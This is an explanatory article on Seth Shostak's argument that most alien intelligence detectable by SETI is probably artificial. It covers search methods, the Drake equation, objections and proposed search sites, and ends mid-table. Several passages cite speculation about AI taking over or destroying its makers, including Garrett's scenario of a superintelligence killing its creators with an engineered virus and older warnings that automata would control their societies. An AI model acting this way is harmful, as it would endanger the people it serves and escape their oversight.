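# Seth Shostak's argument that alien intelligence is likely artificial

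## The search for alien signals and early ideas about machine aliens

Seth Shostak is a radio astronomer at the SETI Institute, a non-profit research organisation. Astronomers carry out SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, mostly by looking for artificial radio or laser signals from space. Shostak argues that any alien intelligence we detect will probably be a machine. His main reason is that a species that invents radio will build thinking machines within a few centuries, and those machines will outlast the species.

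Shostak earned his doctorate at Caltech in 1972 and spent much of the next two decades measuring hydrogen gas in other galaxies. According to the publication list in the SETI Institute's profile *Seth Shostak*, he was also looking for alien signals by 1985, when he and the astronomer Jill Tarter reported a search of the centre of the Milky Way. He joined the Institute in 1991, is now its senior astronomer, and hosts its weekly radio show, Big Picture Science. He has written more than 400 popular articles. Much of what he has said about machine aliens appeared in such articles or in talks, jokes included, so his wording varies from piece to piece.

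### How a search works

SETI researchers use a narrow working definition of intelligence, the ability to build a radio transmitter. Astronomers generally count Frank Drake's 1960 search at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory in West Virginia as the first attempt to find such a species. Drake pointed a 26-metre dish at two nearby Sun-like stars, Tau Ceti and Epsilon Eridani, and scanned 4,000 frequency channels around the 21-centimetre wavelength at which cold hydrogen gas emits. He reckoned that a species wanting attention would choose that wavelength because radio astronomers favour it. He taped the output, printed it on strip charts and looked for signals above the interstellar static, but found none.

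Later searches follow the same plan with millions of channels. Shostak (2009) described the procedure in *When Will We Find the Extraterrestrials?*, an article drawn from a talk at Caltech. A receiver collects more noise when it takes in a wider band, so a sender who wants to be heard should put all the available power into a channel a hertz wide or less. Searchers therefore look for a narrow spike of power and don't check its content for patterns such as the digits of pi. A computer splits the incoming static into channels about 1.4 hertz wide and measures the power in each once a second for four or five minutes. Software then picks out signals that pulse slowly or drift in frequency. The Earth's rotation makes a signal from a distant source drift, so a signal with no drift comes from something that turns with the Earth, such as a transmitter on the ground.

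A typical observation yields a dozen or so candidate signals, which astronomers can usually trace to human sources within ten minutes. In 1997, they needed more than a few hours to trace one to SOHO, a solar research satellite.

Searches for alien signals mainly target stars that might have Earth-like planets. By 2009 astronomers had looked carefully, over a wide range of frequencies, at fewer than 1,000 stars in a galaxy of a couple of hundred billion. Writing for Caltech alumni, Shostak called the assumption behind this choice of targets "comfortably conservative", and his argument about machines would change it.

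### The Drake equation and the Fermi paradox

In 1961 Drake proposed a formula for the number of civilisations astronomers might hope to hear from:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

- N is the number of civilisations in the Milky Way whose signals we could detect now.
- R is the average number of stars that form in the galaxy each year.
- fp is the share of those stars that have planets.
- ne is how many worlds fit for life a typical planetary system contains.
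- fl is the fraction of those planets on which life appears.
- fi is the fraction of living worlds that produce an intelligent species.
- fc is the fraction of intelligent species that build transmitters we could detect.
- L is the lifetime: how many years a civilisation goes on producing detectable signals.

The product of the first six factors is the rate at which new civilisations appear, and multiplying it by L gives N, the number transmitting at any one time. Suppose that ten stars form each year, half of them have planets, each system has two habitable worlds, life starts on half of those worlds, intelligence evolves on one in five worlds with life, and every intelligent species develops radio. Then 10 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 gives one new civilisation a year, so N equals L in years. If civilisations transmit for 100 years, the galaxy holds 100 of them, or one for every two billion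 stars, and if they transmit for a million years, it holds a million, or one for every 200,000 stars.

These inputs are invented. Astronomers can measure some of the real ones, but their only example for L is our own civilisation, which shows only that L is at least about 100 years. Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy who later became NASA's chief historian, noted in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003) that Drake and the astronomer Carl Sagan generally put L near a million years, and that even some pessimists allowed 10,000. He also saw that a long L would both help and hinder SETI. A civilisation found at a random moment of its signalling life is on average L/2 years past its first transmitter. If L is a million years, there are plenty of civilisations to find, but the typical one has had radio for half a million years and may be beyond our understanding. If L is a few hundred years, the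 aliens would be more like us, but there would be hardly any to find.

In the 2009 article, Shostak estimated when astronomers would have checked enough stars to detect a signal, assuming that the speed of the search would keep doubling every 18 months. The date was 2015 using Sagan's guess of a couple of million civilisations, 2023 using the writer Isaac Asimov's guess of 670,000, and 2027 using Drake's guess of 10,000. He bet his audience a cup of coffee that a detection would come within two dozen years. The first two dates have passed without one, but this is evidence against the larger guesses only if the search kept to his schedule.

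The Fermi paradox is the tension between the apparent likelihood of aliens and the lack of any evidence for them. Even slow rockets could carry a species across the galaxy in some tens of millions of years, which is short compared with the galaxy's age of ten billion years or more. If alien civilisations are common, at least one should have reached us long ago, and the physicist Enrico Fermi is supposed to have asked in 1950 where everybody was. The physicist Frank Tipler thought the paradox was a strong enough argument against the existence of aliens that astronomers should abandon SETI.

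Shostak answered that bears have had plenty of time to reach his back garden, but their absence from it does not mean that bears do not exist. This reply works against anyone who infers too much from one place, but less well against Tipler's version of the argument, in which self-reproducing machines fill the whole galaxy, because bears do not spread everywhere.

### Machine aliens before Shostak

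The idea that aliens might be machines is nearly as old as SETI. In the mid-1960s, SETI scientists were also treating artificial intelligence as a possible danger to humanity. Charbonneau (2024), in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, gives the example of the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky, who warned in 1965 that creating artificial intelligent beings might prove a fatal crisis for a developing civilisation. A year later, Shklovsky and Sagan published *Intelligent Life in the Universe*, in which they expected humans to build artificial beings that could improve themselves and would probably live much longer than people. They saw this longevity as an advantage for radio contact, since an exchange of messages could take centuries.

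Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway went further in another book of 1966. They wrote that any society that developed highly intelligent automata must expect the automata to control it, unless it limited their intelligence and periodically erased their memories. Dick thinks that Shklovsky and Sagan's more general book overshadowed theirs, and SETI researchers continued for four decades with biological aliens in mind. One exception was the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who suggested in a 1981 interview that humanity might change over to electronic life in about a hundred years and periodically replace its bodies with new models. "It seems that electronic life is better," he said, as Jaime Green recounts in The Daily Beast's *Have Aliens Evolved Into Intelligent Machines?*, an extract from a 2023 book.

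Artificial intelligence featured substantially in MacGowan and Ordway's book, but Dick thought nobody had yet carried the idea of machine aliens to its logical conclusion. In 2003 he argued in full for a "postbiological universe", in which most intelligence began with living species but now runs on machines. He reasoned that Sun-like stars with rocky planets could have formed in our galaxy ten billion years ago or more. If intelligence takes about five billion years to evolve, as it roughly did here, the first civilisations would have arisen four or five billion years before us. He also argued that civilisations can last, since even a nuclear war would probably leave somewhere from which technology could recover. Finally, he observed that culture changes far faster than biology. Almost everything people do with their brains has changed over the past 100,000 years, while the brain itself has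 stayed the same.

Dick proposed the Intelligence Principle to predict how culture would evolve. According to this principle, improving knowledge and intelligence is the central driving force of cultural evolution, and "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". A society that can raise its intelligence, through genetic engineering or building artificial minds, will do so, or will refuse at its own peril because rivals will overtake it. Dick used this principle to set rough thresholds. Civilisations with less than 100 years of technology are biological, those with 100 to 1,000 years are mixtures of organism and machine, and those with more than 1,000 years are almost certainly postbiological.

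The principle gives a reason, based on motive and competition, to expect that societies will build superior minds. An argument about timescales, such as the one Shostak later made central, compares how long the biological and machine stages last. It can hold even if many societies never build machines, as long as the machines built by the others endure. Dick used both arguments. He estimated that only one civilisation in a million is biological, based solely on dividing a biological stage of about a thousand years by a lifetime of a billion. If civilisations typically last 10,000 years, the same division gives one in ten.

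The Intelligence Principle is the weaker half of Dick's case. He admitted that there is no accepted theory of cultural evolution, on Earth or elsewhere, and that he was extrapolating current trends. He answered the objection that people might forbid their own replacement by saying that such scruples may weaken over long periods, which comes close to assuming the principle. Green objects that Dick treats technological advance as the whole of cultural progress. Caleb Scharf, who headed Columbia University's astrobiology programme, told Green that machine intelligence was one path life might take, but that he did not think it inevitable.

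Charbonneau has a different worry, that astronomers' ideas about aliens reflect the concerns of their own time. Astronomers who feared nuclear war during the Cold War imagined civilisations that blew themselves up, and astronomers living through the rise of AI now imagine a cosmos full of it. The belief in machine aliens could still be true, whatever its origin, but every version of it generalises from a single planet whose own transition to machine intelligence is incomplete.

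### What Shostak wrote before 2010

Machine aliens were already a minor part of Shostak's work by 1998. Over the next eleven years, he made them central to it and grew more confident about them.

In *The Shape of Intelligence*, a 1998 magazine piece subtitled "Why E.T. Should Look Familiar", Shostak used engineering rules to work out what an intelligent alien's body would be like. Doubling an animal's dimensions makes it four times as strong, because strength depends on the cross-section of its muscles, but eight times as heavy, so very large animals are clumsy. Very small warm-blooded animals lose heat so fast that they spend their lives eating. He concluded that an intelligent alien would weigh between ten pounds and ten tons, live on land, have more than two limbs and fewer than a dozen, and carry its brain and probably two eyes in a head. The essay mentions microchips only as an analogy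 for complexity and does not discuss machine aliens.

The essay was an extract from Shostak's book *Sharing the Universe*, which did discuss machine aliens. Dick cited seven pages of the book among the few earlier treatments of the subject. In a short review for Publishers Weekly, the critic complained about "excessive speculation about artificial intelligence in space".

Shostak gave a fuller statement in 2001 in *The Outlook for Cosmic Company*, where he used the idea of intelligent machines to answer a Professor DeVore, who held that we will never hear an alien transmitter because intelligence is rare. In the section *Human Dispersion*, he argued that humans face a bottleneck of only a few centuries in which they could exterminate themselves, after which colonies across the solar system would make them very hard to wipe out. Survival would give them time to engineer their successors. In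 the next section, *Living Machines*, he argued that those successors could redesign themselves without waiting for natural selection. A machine that needed more memory, for example, could build and insert the circuitry. Travelling at about one per cent of the speed of light, such machines could spread through the galaxy within a few tens of millions of years. Intelligence could therefore be widespread even if it rarely arises, though Shostak said only that he did not consider this "unlikely". The argument also makes the absence of such machines here harder to explain, since they could go everywhere.

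In a later interview with The Independent, reported in Connor's *It came from outer space*, Shostak discussed both biological and machine aliens. He described the familiar body plan, with its limits on size and its two eyes, but said that while this might describe how the alien evolved, "it may not tell us much about the critter that we actually find". A more advanced civilisation, he said, would probably have built thinking machines, whose first task would be to design something better than themselves, and we would be more likely to meet the machines than their makers. The 1998 essay can therefore be read as describing the machines' biological ancestors.

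By 2009 Shostak had stopped hedging. "I think that E.T. will not be flesh and blood," he told the Caltech audience, and he complained that even his SETI colleagues half-consciously expected "soft, squishy guys, just like us". He argued that biology has little room left to improve. The human brain took three million years to grow from one pound to three, and much larger heads would be hard to give birth to, whereas his own computers had become a thousand times faster in about thirty years. He predicted that a desktop machine would match the computing power of a human brain by 2020, but said his argument would hold even if thinking machines did not arrive until 2050 or 2100. In this talk he first called his reasoning "a timescale argument".

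In the talk, Shostak underestimated how long a desktop computer would take to go from matching one human brain to matching the whole species. He said twenty years, but matching nearly seven billion brains takes about 33 doublings in computing power, or roughly fifty years at the 18-month rate he used for his telescopes. Twenty years would multiply the power only about ten thousand times. The error does not affect the argument he published the following year, which needs only that the interval be short compared with the galaxy's billions of years.

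## The 2010 argument that most alien intelligence is artificial

Shostak took his timescale argument to other specialists in October 2009, at the 60th International Astronautical Congress in Daejeon, South Korea. In the abstract of his talk, *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care* (2009), he warned that searches aimed at habitable planets "may be chasing a very short-lived prey", because a species develops synthetic intelligence soon after it learns to communicate across space. A five-page paper with almost the same title followed in the journal Acta Astronautica, which put it online in July 2010, as Edwards reported in *SETI may be looking in the wrong places* (2010). The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

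1. Astronomers can detect an alien species only if it has built radio transmitters or powerful lasers.
2. A species that can build these will build thinking machines within a few centuries.
3. The machines will design their own successors, so they will improve much faster than living things evolve.
4. Machines have no obvious limit on their lifespan, so they will outlast the species that built them.
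5. Most of the intelligence we could detect is therefore artificial.

The premise about detection restates SETI's working definition of intelligence. In an interview with Jennifer Abbasi, *SETI's Seth Shostak on How, When, and Where We Will Meet Aliens*, Shostak said that a signal does not show whether its senders have art or music, or whether they are "little, soft, squishy gray guys" or thinking machines hanging in space.

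Shostak bases his timing on human history. "By 1900 you had radio; by 1945 you had computers," he said in Popular Science's *Our first contact with aliens might be with their robots*. He is flexible about how long the remaining step, from computers to machines that think, will take. He told Abbasi that it might take from 10 to 200 years, and told Gizmodo that it would probably take 50 to 100. He rejects only the view that it will never happen.

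In Space.com's *Looking for E.T.?*, Shostak said that an intelligent machine would be immortal in a sense, because it could keep repairing itself as long as it had energy and materials, and that it would not need a planet with liquid water.

Shostak restated the argument after a three-day symposium sponsored by the John Templeton Foundation in September 2015. A dozen researchers met at Chicheley Hall, north of London, to discuss exoplanets and postbiological intelligence. The astronomer Martin Rees and the physicist Paul Davies chaired the meeting. The International Journal of Astrobiology published seven of the talks, and Shostak wrote in his *Introduction* (2017) to them that thinking machines would follow "within a century or two" of radio and lasers. He was certain that these machines would dwarf our abilities. He was more careful about aliens than he had been in his interviews. He had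 told Abbasi that most of the intelligence out there "must be" artificial, but here he wrote that the consequences for SETI would be profound "assuming that something similar happens to other technological societies".

### Self-improvement and "winner take all"

Natural selection works on random mutations, which arise regardless of what an organism will need. Most of them are harmful, so a species loses offspring for each improvement it gains, as the chemist Steven Benner stressed in a symposium paper published with the SETI Institute's *Introduction*. A machine as capable as its own engineers could improve without these losses. It would find faults in its design, build a better version and load that version with everything it had learned. The new version would be a better engineer and could repeat the process sooner.

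Living things might learn to do something similar. Benner thinks humans are about a scientific generation away from deliberately editing the genes they pass on, and that any species able to reach us will probably have escaped Darwinian evolution this way. Machines would still have better hardware. The philosopher Susan Schneider noted in Nautilus in 2016 that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while transistors switch billions of times.

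Shostak has given very different figures for the speed of the process. In 2010 he said that within five years of the first machine with one person's intellect, its successor would be more intelligent than all humanity combined. If intelligence grew in proportion to computing power, this would take 33 doublings, one every 55 days, which is ten times the usual rate of one every 18 months. He later told Green, in the extract in The Daily Beast, that the same step would take thirty years, which would require one doubling every eleven months.

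By the time Schneider wrote, programs had already beaten the best human players at chess and Go, which few of their programmers could have done. This counts against the objection some scientists make, mentioned in Smithsonian Magazine's account of Shostak's argument, that machines can become only as smart as their designers.

Chrisantha Fernando, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made a subtler objection at Chicheley Hall. A program that improves itself in ways its designer did not foresee has to work by trial and error, and on hard problems most trials fail. It must therefore keep the old version in case the new one is worse. With enough computing power it can test many variants at once, and Fernando argued that the most efficient way to use them is to let the better ones overwrite parts of the worse ones, which is natural selection. He admitted that there was no proof of this. If he is right,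 Shostak was wrong to contrast design with Darwinian evolution. The objection does not undermine Shostak's timescale, however, because selection inside a computer does not have to wait for animals to grow up and breed.

Shostak also concluded from the speed of self-improvement that the first machines to appear might dominate the intelligence of the whole galaxy, which he called a "winner take all" scenario. Suppose one society builds thinking machines a million years before the next, a small gap when some stars are billions of years older than the Sun. If both sets of machines improve at the same rate without limit, the later ones never catch up. If physical limits stop improvement, both eventually reach the same level, and the first machines stay ahead only if they have already taken the best sources of energy and materials.

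They could manage that with a head start of tens of millions of years, the time slow craft need to cross the galaxy, and the journeys would take little energy. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) calculates that a ten-kilogram probe travelling at one per cent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space could gather in a few hours. Ivliev infers from the lack of alien artefacts near us that no old society capable of this arose within reach. Small probes would be easy to miss, but the more of the galaxy the winner is supposed to have taken, the more our apparently untouched solar system counts against the idea.

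The main conclusion does not depend on a single winner, or even on self-improvement. Machines that stayed only as clever as their makers would still eventually outnumber them if the machines lasted long enough.

### A worked example

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Shostak. Suppose that new radio-using societies arise at a steady rate of r a year. The number in any stage at a given moment is then the rate at which societies enter that stage multiplied by the years it lasts, just as the Drake equation multiplies a rate by a lifetime. The other quantities are:

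- f is the share of radio societies that build lasting machines.
- B is how many years those societies use radio before their machines take over.
- M is how many years the machines last.
- N is how many years a society stays on the air if it never builds such machines. (In the Drake equation, N stands for a number of civilisations.)
- d is how easily we can detect a machine society compared with a biological one, so d = 1 means equally easily.

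At any moment there are rfM machine societies, rfB biological societies on their way to building machines, and r(1 − f)N that never will. After weighting the machines by d, r cancels out:

machine share of detectable societies = dfM / (dfM + fB + (1 − f)N)

The share of alien intelligence that is artificial is therefore the same whether life is common or rare. Davies argued at the symposium that nobody can estimate how often life begins on Earth-like planets, and that the probability might be infinitesimally small. That probability greatly affects whether there is any alien intelligence to find, but not how much of it would be artificial.

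With B at 300 years and N at 10,000, the formula gives these results:

| f | M (years) | d | Machine share | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 99.97% | Every radio society builds lasting machines |
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 99% | Half of them do |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 50% | One in a hundred does |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1 | 1% | The machines die out within a century |
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 9% | Machines are a thousand times harder to detect |

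The first three rows test the premise that radio societies build thinking machines. Shostak speaks as if f were 1, but f could be much lower before his conclusion failed. Machines still make up half the total when only one society in 100 builds them. The fourth row tests the premise that machines last, and the conclusion fails. The last row tests an assumption missing from the numbered premises, that machines keep producing signals as noticeable as those of living societies. Without it, most intelligence could be artificial while most of what we detect is biological.

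Raising B, the delay between radio and thinking machines, from 300 years to 10,000 lowers the 99 per cent figure only to 98. N matters much more. Shostak compares the machines with the brief biological stage that came before them, but the relevant comparison for a search is with societies that never build lasting machines and keep transmitting. If those societies also last a million years, the machine share is roughly equal to f, and it exceeds half only if most societies build machines.

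The formula counts each society once, so it understates how easy it would be to find machines that had spread to many stars. If one machine intelligence outcompeted all the others, the steady rate of new societies in the formula would be meaningless.

### Objections to the premises

Shostak has acknowledged that he is generalising from one species. In 2010 he told BBC News that thinking machines follow radio within a few hundred years, "at least if we're any example" (quoted in Marketplace's *Search for artificial intelligence in space, not radio waves*, 2010). The human example supports his timing better than the rest of his argument, because humans went from radio to computers in 45 years, but nobody has seen a society of machines last even a century. This gap matters because the result depends far more on M than on B.

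Caleb Scharf questions f, the fraction of societies that build intelligent machines, because he doubts that the machine stage is inevitable. He accepts much of the rest of the argument. He told Green that it made more sense to imagine machine intelligence lasting for millions of years, and that biology copes badly with radiation between the stars. But the argument does not require the machine stage to be inevitable. If machines last a hundred times longer than other societies, they would make up half of those we could detect even if only about one society in a hundred built them. Dick's Intelligence Principle would push f close to 1, but Shostak does not need it.

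*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) gives a reason why f might be close to zero. It argues that machines will never become conscious, so they will remain tools and stop working when the last of their makers dies. It cites as evidence that we see no machines colonising the galaxy, but we would also see none if there were no aliens. The link to consciousness is also doubtful. To outlast its makers, a machine must be able to repair itself and have some goal that keeps it running, and it is not obvious that either requires consciousness.

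Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, challenges the premise that machines last. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), he argues that societies develop dangerous AI before they have settled other planets, so a single disaster can wipe them out. He puts the lifetime of a radio-using civilisation at 100 to 200 years. Fairly optimistic inputs to the Drake equation give one new civilisation of this kind in the galaxy every hundred years, so only one or two exist at any time, which would explain why astronomers have detected none.

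Garrett describes two kinds of disaster that have opposite effects on Shostak's argument. In one, rival groups put AI in charge of weapons and a conflict escalates into nuclear war, which destroys both people and machines. In the other, a superintelligent machine kills its makers, for example with an engineered virus. This shortens the biological stage but leaves the machine running, which makes detecting a machine more likely. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) also raises the point that the window of 100 to 200 years may apply to the makers and not to the machines that replace them. Garrett answers that surviving machines would be well suited to spreading through the galaxy, yet astronomers see no sign of civilisations spanning many stars. That is good evidence against conspicuous machine empires but much weaker evidence against modest ones.

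Shostak had already considered short lifetimes in the abstract of a 2011 talk, *Seeking Intelligence Far Beyond Our Own*. He argued that if civilisations last less than 10,000 years, searches for signals have little chance of success, so a realistic search should assume senders far more advanced than us. In the 2012 version, he lowered the threshold to 1,000 years. This is sensible advice about how to use telescope time, since a search that assumes short lifetimes is likely to fail anyway. But it gives no reason to think that long-lived societies exist, and an old society could still be biological.

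In *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), Garrett allows that machines may last for a very long time and asks how long we could detect them. A technology becomes visible across interstellar distances at some level of development, Kmin, and disappears from view at a higher level, Kmax, when its users replace it with something our instruments cannot recognise. If technology improves exponentially at a rate α, the time between the two is

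τ = ln(Kmax/Kmin) / α

Garrett guesses that a technology improves a millionfold between the two levels, which makes the logarithm about 14. If capability doubles every 25 years, as he thinks human knowledge did around 1950, α is about 0.03 and the window lasts around 500 years. Machines that doubled their capability every year would be visible for only about 20 years. If they are visible for 20 years out of a million, the machine share in the worked example, with f at 0.5, falls to about 0.2 per cent. The rapid self-improvement that is supposed to make machines dominant would also shorten the time they are visible, so searches would tend to find societies that develop slowly.

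The result depends much more on the assumption that old technology disappears than on the millionfold figure, which hardly affects it because the formula uses only its logarithm. A single long-lived beacon could cancel the whole effect, and Garrett concedes that a society might leave one running for thousands of years, or keep old equipment because replacing it is expensive.

Rebecca Charbonneau, who names Shostak among the astronomers who expect to find AI in space, questions where the premises come from. She says that we know nothing about how technological societies other than our own develop. This criticism is awkward for Shostak because he accuses his colleagues of self-centredness for imagining aliens like us. He told Green that if the aliens are "what we will become, then the aliens are machines", which still takes humanity as the model, though it uses our expected future instead of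 our present.

This criticism applies less to some of his premises than to others. The claim that a repairable machine can outlast an animal rests on engineering and should hold anywhere. Whether a society chooses to build such machines, and whether the machines then choose to transmit, depends on motives, which we know only from ourselves. Charbonneau does not think that projection makes SETI worthless. She suggests that worries about the climate may have encouraged astronomers to look for industrial pollution in the atmospheres of other planets, a search they can carry out.

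In the 2021 Guardian essay that Charbonneau cites, Shostak added an argument that depends less on human history. Stars are so far apart that a journey between them would probably outlast any living traveller, whereas machines "won't complain if they're cooped up in a spaceship", as IFLScience quotes him. This is a good reason to expect any visitors to be machines, but it doesn't apply to the senders of radio signals, which travel just as well from a biological society.

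### Where Rees and Schneider differ from Shostak

Martin Rees, Britain's 15th Astronomer Royal, reaches Shostak's conclusion by a similar comparison of timescales. In The Conversation in 2021, he wrote that an organic civilisation may last a few millennia at most, while its electronic descendants could continue for billions of years, so the Drake equation needs a new interpretation. One reason he gives for machines succeeding organic life is that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of a living brain. He also imagines a more gradual transition, in which pioneers on Mars might alter their genes and add machine parts to their bodies. However, he thinks AI is likely to come to dominate the Earth, perhaps before any colony can support itself.

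Rees expects much less from the search than Shostak does. Shostak bet a cup of coffee on a detection within two dozen years, while Rees wrote in his symposium paper that few people would bet more than one per cent on success. Rees doubts that a signal would be a message we could decode, and thinks it would more likely be a by-product or malfunction of some machine beyond our understanding. He would still look first at Earth-like planets around long-lived stars, although Shostak's argument casts doubt on those targets.

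The two also disagree about what machines would do with their advantage. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio argue that machines that evolve without natural selection need not be aggressive or expansionist, which is hard to reconcile with "winner take all". If Fernando is right that open-ended intelligence requires selection, Rees and Livio's reason for expecting restraint no longer holds.

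Schneider calls her version of the timescale argument the "short window observation". She prefers the word "postbiological" to "artificial", because a mind might become superintelligent through improvements to living tissue, and such a mind would be neither an ordinary animal nor what most people mean by AI. It would not clearly fit either of Shostak's two categories.

She also asks whether the machines would be conscious. Shostak's test for intelligence doesn't cover this, since it requires only a working transmitter. In humans, consciousness is associated with slow, deliberate attention to new tasks, and a machine that had already mastered everything might not need it. Engineers might also choose not to build conscious machines, to avoid accusations of slavery. Schneider therefore thinks the most intelligent beings in the universe may feel nothing, and she considers them potentially more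 dangerous than biological aliens. She thinks astronomers should listen for signals but not send powerful ones until humans are confident that superintelligent AI poses no threat to them.

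## Where machine aliens might be and how to look for them

Machines would need only energy and materials, not the Earth-like planets that most SETI searches target. In 2010, Shostak therefore suggested that astronomers also look at places where no animal could live. In *Looking for E.T.?*, he named hot stars, black holes, neutron stars (the collapsed cores of dead stars) and Bok globules, which are small, dense, very cold clouds of gas and dust where stars can form. Popular Science's *Search For Aliens Should Include Intelligent Machines, Says SETI Astronomer* reports that he also recommended the centres of galaxies.

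Shostak asked for only "at least a few percent of our time". Three per cent of a year on one telescope is about 260 hours, enough to look at some 3,000 sites for five minutes each. He did not want his colleagues to stop searching habitable planets. In a 2016 talk described in *Electronic E.T.* (Wall, 2016), he said that simple life might still inhabit a world whose most intelligent inhabitants had become digital and left long ago.

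Distance is a bigger obstacle than telescope time. Shostak explained in Modern CTO's *Thinking Bigger About Life & the Universe with Seth Shostak* that SETI antennas favour stars within 100 or 200 light-years, because signals from further away might be too weak to find. The centre of our galaxy is about 26,000 light-years away. A signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a transmitter there would need about 17,000 times the power of one at 200 light-years to look equally bright from Earth. But a telescope aimed at the centre takes in a great many stars at once. Shostak and Tarter had searched there by 1985, and Garrett cites a 2021 search of the same region by Breakthrough Listen, which the billionaire Yuri Milner has funded since 2015.

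### Computing in the cold

A Bok globule attracts machines, on Shostak's account, because it is a good place to get rid of heat. Its temperature is about 10 kelvin, or ten degrees above absolute zero. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information costs at least this much energy, which ends up as heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 10 K it is about 1 × 10⁻²² joules, so the same energy allows thirty times as many erasures. Today's chips use many thousands of times the minimum, so this saving would matter only to machines that already operated close to the minimum.

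The cold also makes a computer slow. A machine in space loses heat mainly by radiating it, at a rate proportional to the fourth power of the radiator's temperature. A square metre of radiator emits 810,000 times less heat at 10 K than at 300 K. Even with the thirtyfold saving in energy per erasure, the cold machine can perform only one erasure for every 27,000 performed by the warm one with a radiator of the same size.

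A similar trade-off applies around a star. A solar-powered computer that moved 100 times further out would be ten times colder, so it could do ten times as much computing per joule, but it would collect 10,000 times less energy and do only a thousandth of the computing overall. A machine with a fixed store of fuel and plenty of time should therefore go somewhere cold, while one that needs to compute quickly should stay near a bright star. Shostak's list includes both kinds of site, and choosing between them means guessing the machines' goals.

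Ćirković and Bradbury had already made a different guess in 2006, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*. They started from Dick's Intelligence Principle and assumed that advanced societies would try to get as much computing as possible out of each unit of energy. A solid object between the stars is warmed mainly by starlight, which gets dimmer away from the galaxy's centre. In the far outskirts, the object's temperature falls with the square root of its distance from the centre, so a computer four times as far out can do twice as much per joule. The lowest temperature it can reach this way is 2.7 K, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, where it can do about 110 times as much per joule as at room temperature. Ćirković and Bradbury expected societies to migrate outwards until matter became too scarce, and to settle in a ring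 around the edge of the Milky Way.

This puts the machines about as far as possible from Shostak's galactic centre, which Ćirković and Bradbury thought a poor site because supernovae and other violent events are more common in the inner galaxy. They also doubted that giant molecular clouds, the larger relatives of Bok globules, would be good sites. These are just as cold, but they form massive stars and break up within about a million years. Physics alone doesn't settle the disagreement. It determines how much energy computing takes at each temperature, but the choice of site also depends on whether energy, speed or safety matters most to the machines.

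### Stray beams and artifacts

In the 2016 talk, Shostak suggested watching lines of sight that join two energy-rich places, to intercept messages between machines. If two such places line up as seen from Earth, a beam sent from the further one to the nearer one will continue towards us, even if the machines don't know or care that we exist. The method works only for pairs that line up almost exactly, because the beams are narrow. A 100-metre dish transmitting at a wavelength of three centimetres illuminates roughly one part in 200 million of the sky.

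There may also be few interstellar messages to intercept. Ćirković and Bradbury doubted that an advanced machine society would spread between the stars, since light-speed delays would isolate its distant parts. They expected it to resemble a city-state more than an empire, and thought its compactness would make it hard to detect from afar.

Shostak has also become interested in artifacts. In *If ET Exists, We'll Find Him in the Next 20 Years* (Nautilus, 2016), he argued that we can detect a signal only if our instruments are on when it arrives, so a message that reached Earth in the time of the dinosaurs is lost. An artifact could still be found long after it was left. He proposed searching the Moon and the Lagrange points, where an object can keep its position relative to the Earth and the Moon. He also mentioned the gamma-ray exhaust of antimatter rockets, which we could recognize because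 they would move quickly across the sky. However, an artifact beyond the solar system has to be enormous for us to see it. A Dyson sphere, a vast set of energy collectors surrounding a star, might be large enough.

Researchers affiliated with the SETI Institute have since proposed using AI to screen lunar soil for microscopic artificial grains, according to International Business Times UK's *SETI Scientists Propose Using AI to Search Through Lunar Soil* (2026). They presented no evidence that such grains exist.

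Ivliev gives a reason why there might be something to find close to home. He expects old machine societies to send out small, quiet probes carrying archives and genetic material, as backups in case of disaster. About 10,000 star systems lie within 100 light-years of a typical sender, so launching one probe a year would cover them all in 10,000 years. Ivliev considers this rational whenever

pV > c

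where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that destroys a society with no backup, V is the value the society puts on its own survival and knowledge, and c is the cost of the programme as a share of its energy budget.

Because c is tiny, Ivliev thinks at least some societies would go ahead. But the inequality omits the chance that a backup works, and V depends entirely on the machines' goals. Ivliev is answering the astrophysicist Sergey Popov, who thinks rational AI would see no point in spreading across the galaxy, because the motives for doing so are mostly prestige and romance.

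### Why visitors would be machines

In a 2021 essay for The Guardian, Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, pointed out that even Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is 25 trillion miles away, and that our fastest rockets would take 75,000 years to get there. He therefore concluded, in a passage quoted by IFLScience, that "any aliens that trek to our planet" were unlikely to be carbon-based.

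The argument about travel time does not apply to aliens who send signals, because a signal from Proxima would reach us in 4.2 years. Faster craft would weaken the argument even for visitors. At a tenth of the speed of light, the trip from Proxima would take 42 years, which a human could survive, though most stars are much further away.

Finding an alien probe would not show that machines had replaced its makers. Humans are biological, and everything we have sent beyond the Moon has been a machine. A probe on the Moon would fit Shostak's prediction that alien visitors would be machines, but it would leave open his larger claim that the galaxy's dominant intelligence is likely artificial.

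Shostak does not believe that aliens have visited Earth. He told Modern CTO that there is no science in the claims about alien craft. When the host said that he would send a drone if he were the aliens, Shostak replied that such arguments depend on assumptions about the aliens' priorities, and "obviously, we have no idea about that". His own list of search sites arguably depends on similar assumptions.

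### Would we notice them?

All these searches depend on the machines producing something that we can recognise. Garrett's model of a shrinking detection window suggests that they might not do so for long. At his optimistic rate of one new technological civilisation in the galaxy per century, the number visible at any time is the length of the window in years divided by 100:

| Time for technology to double | Detection window | Civilisations visible now |
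|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 2,000 years | 20 |
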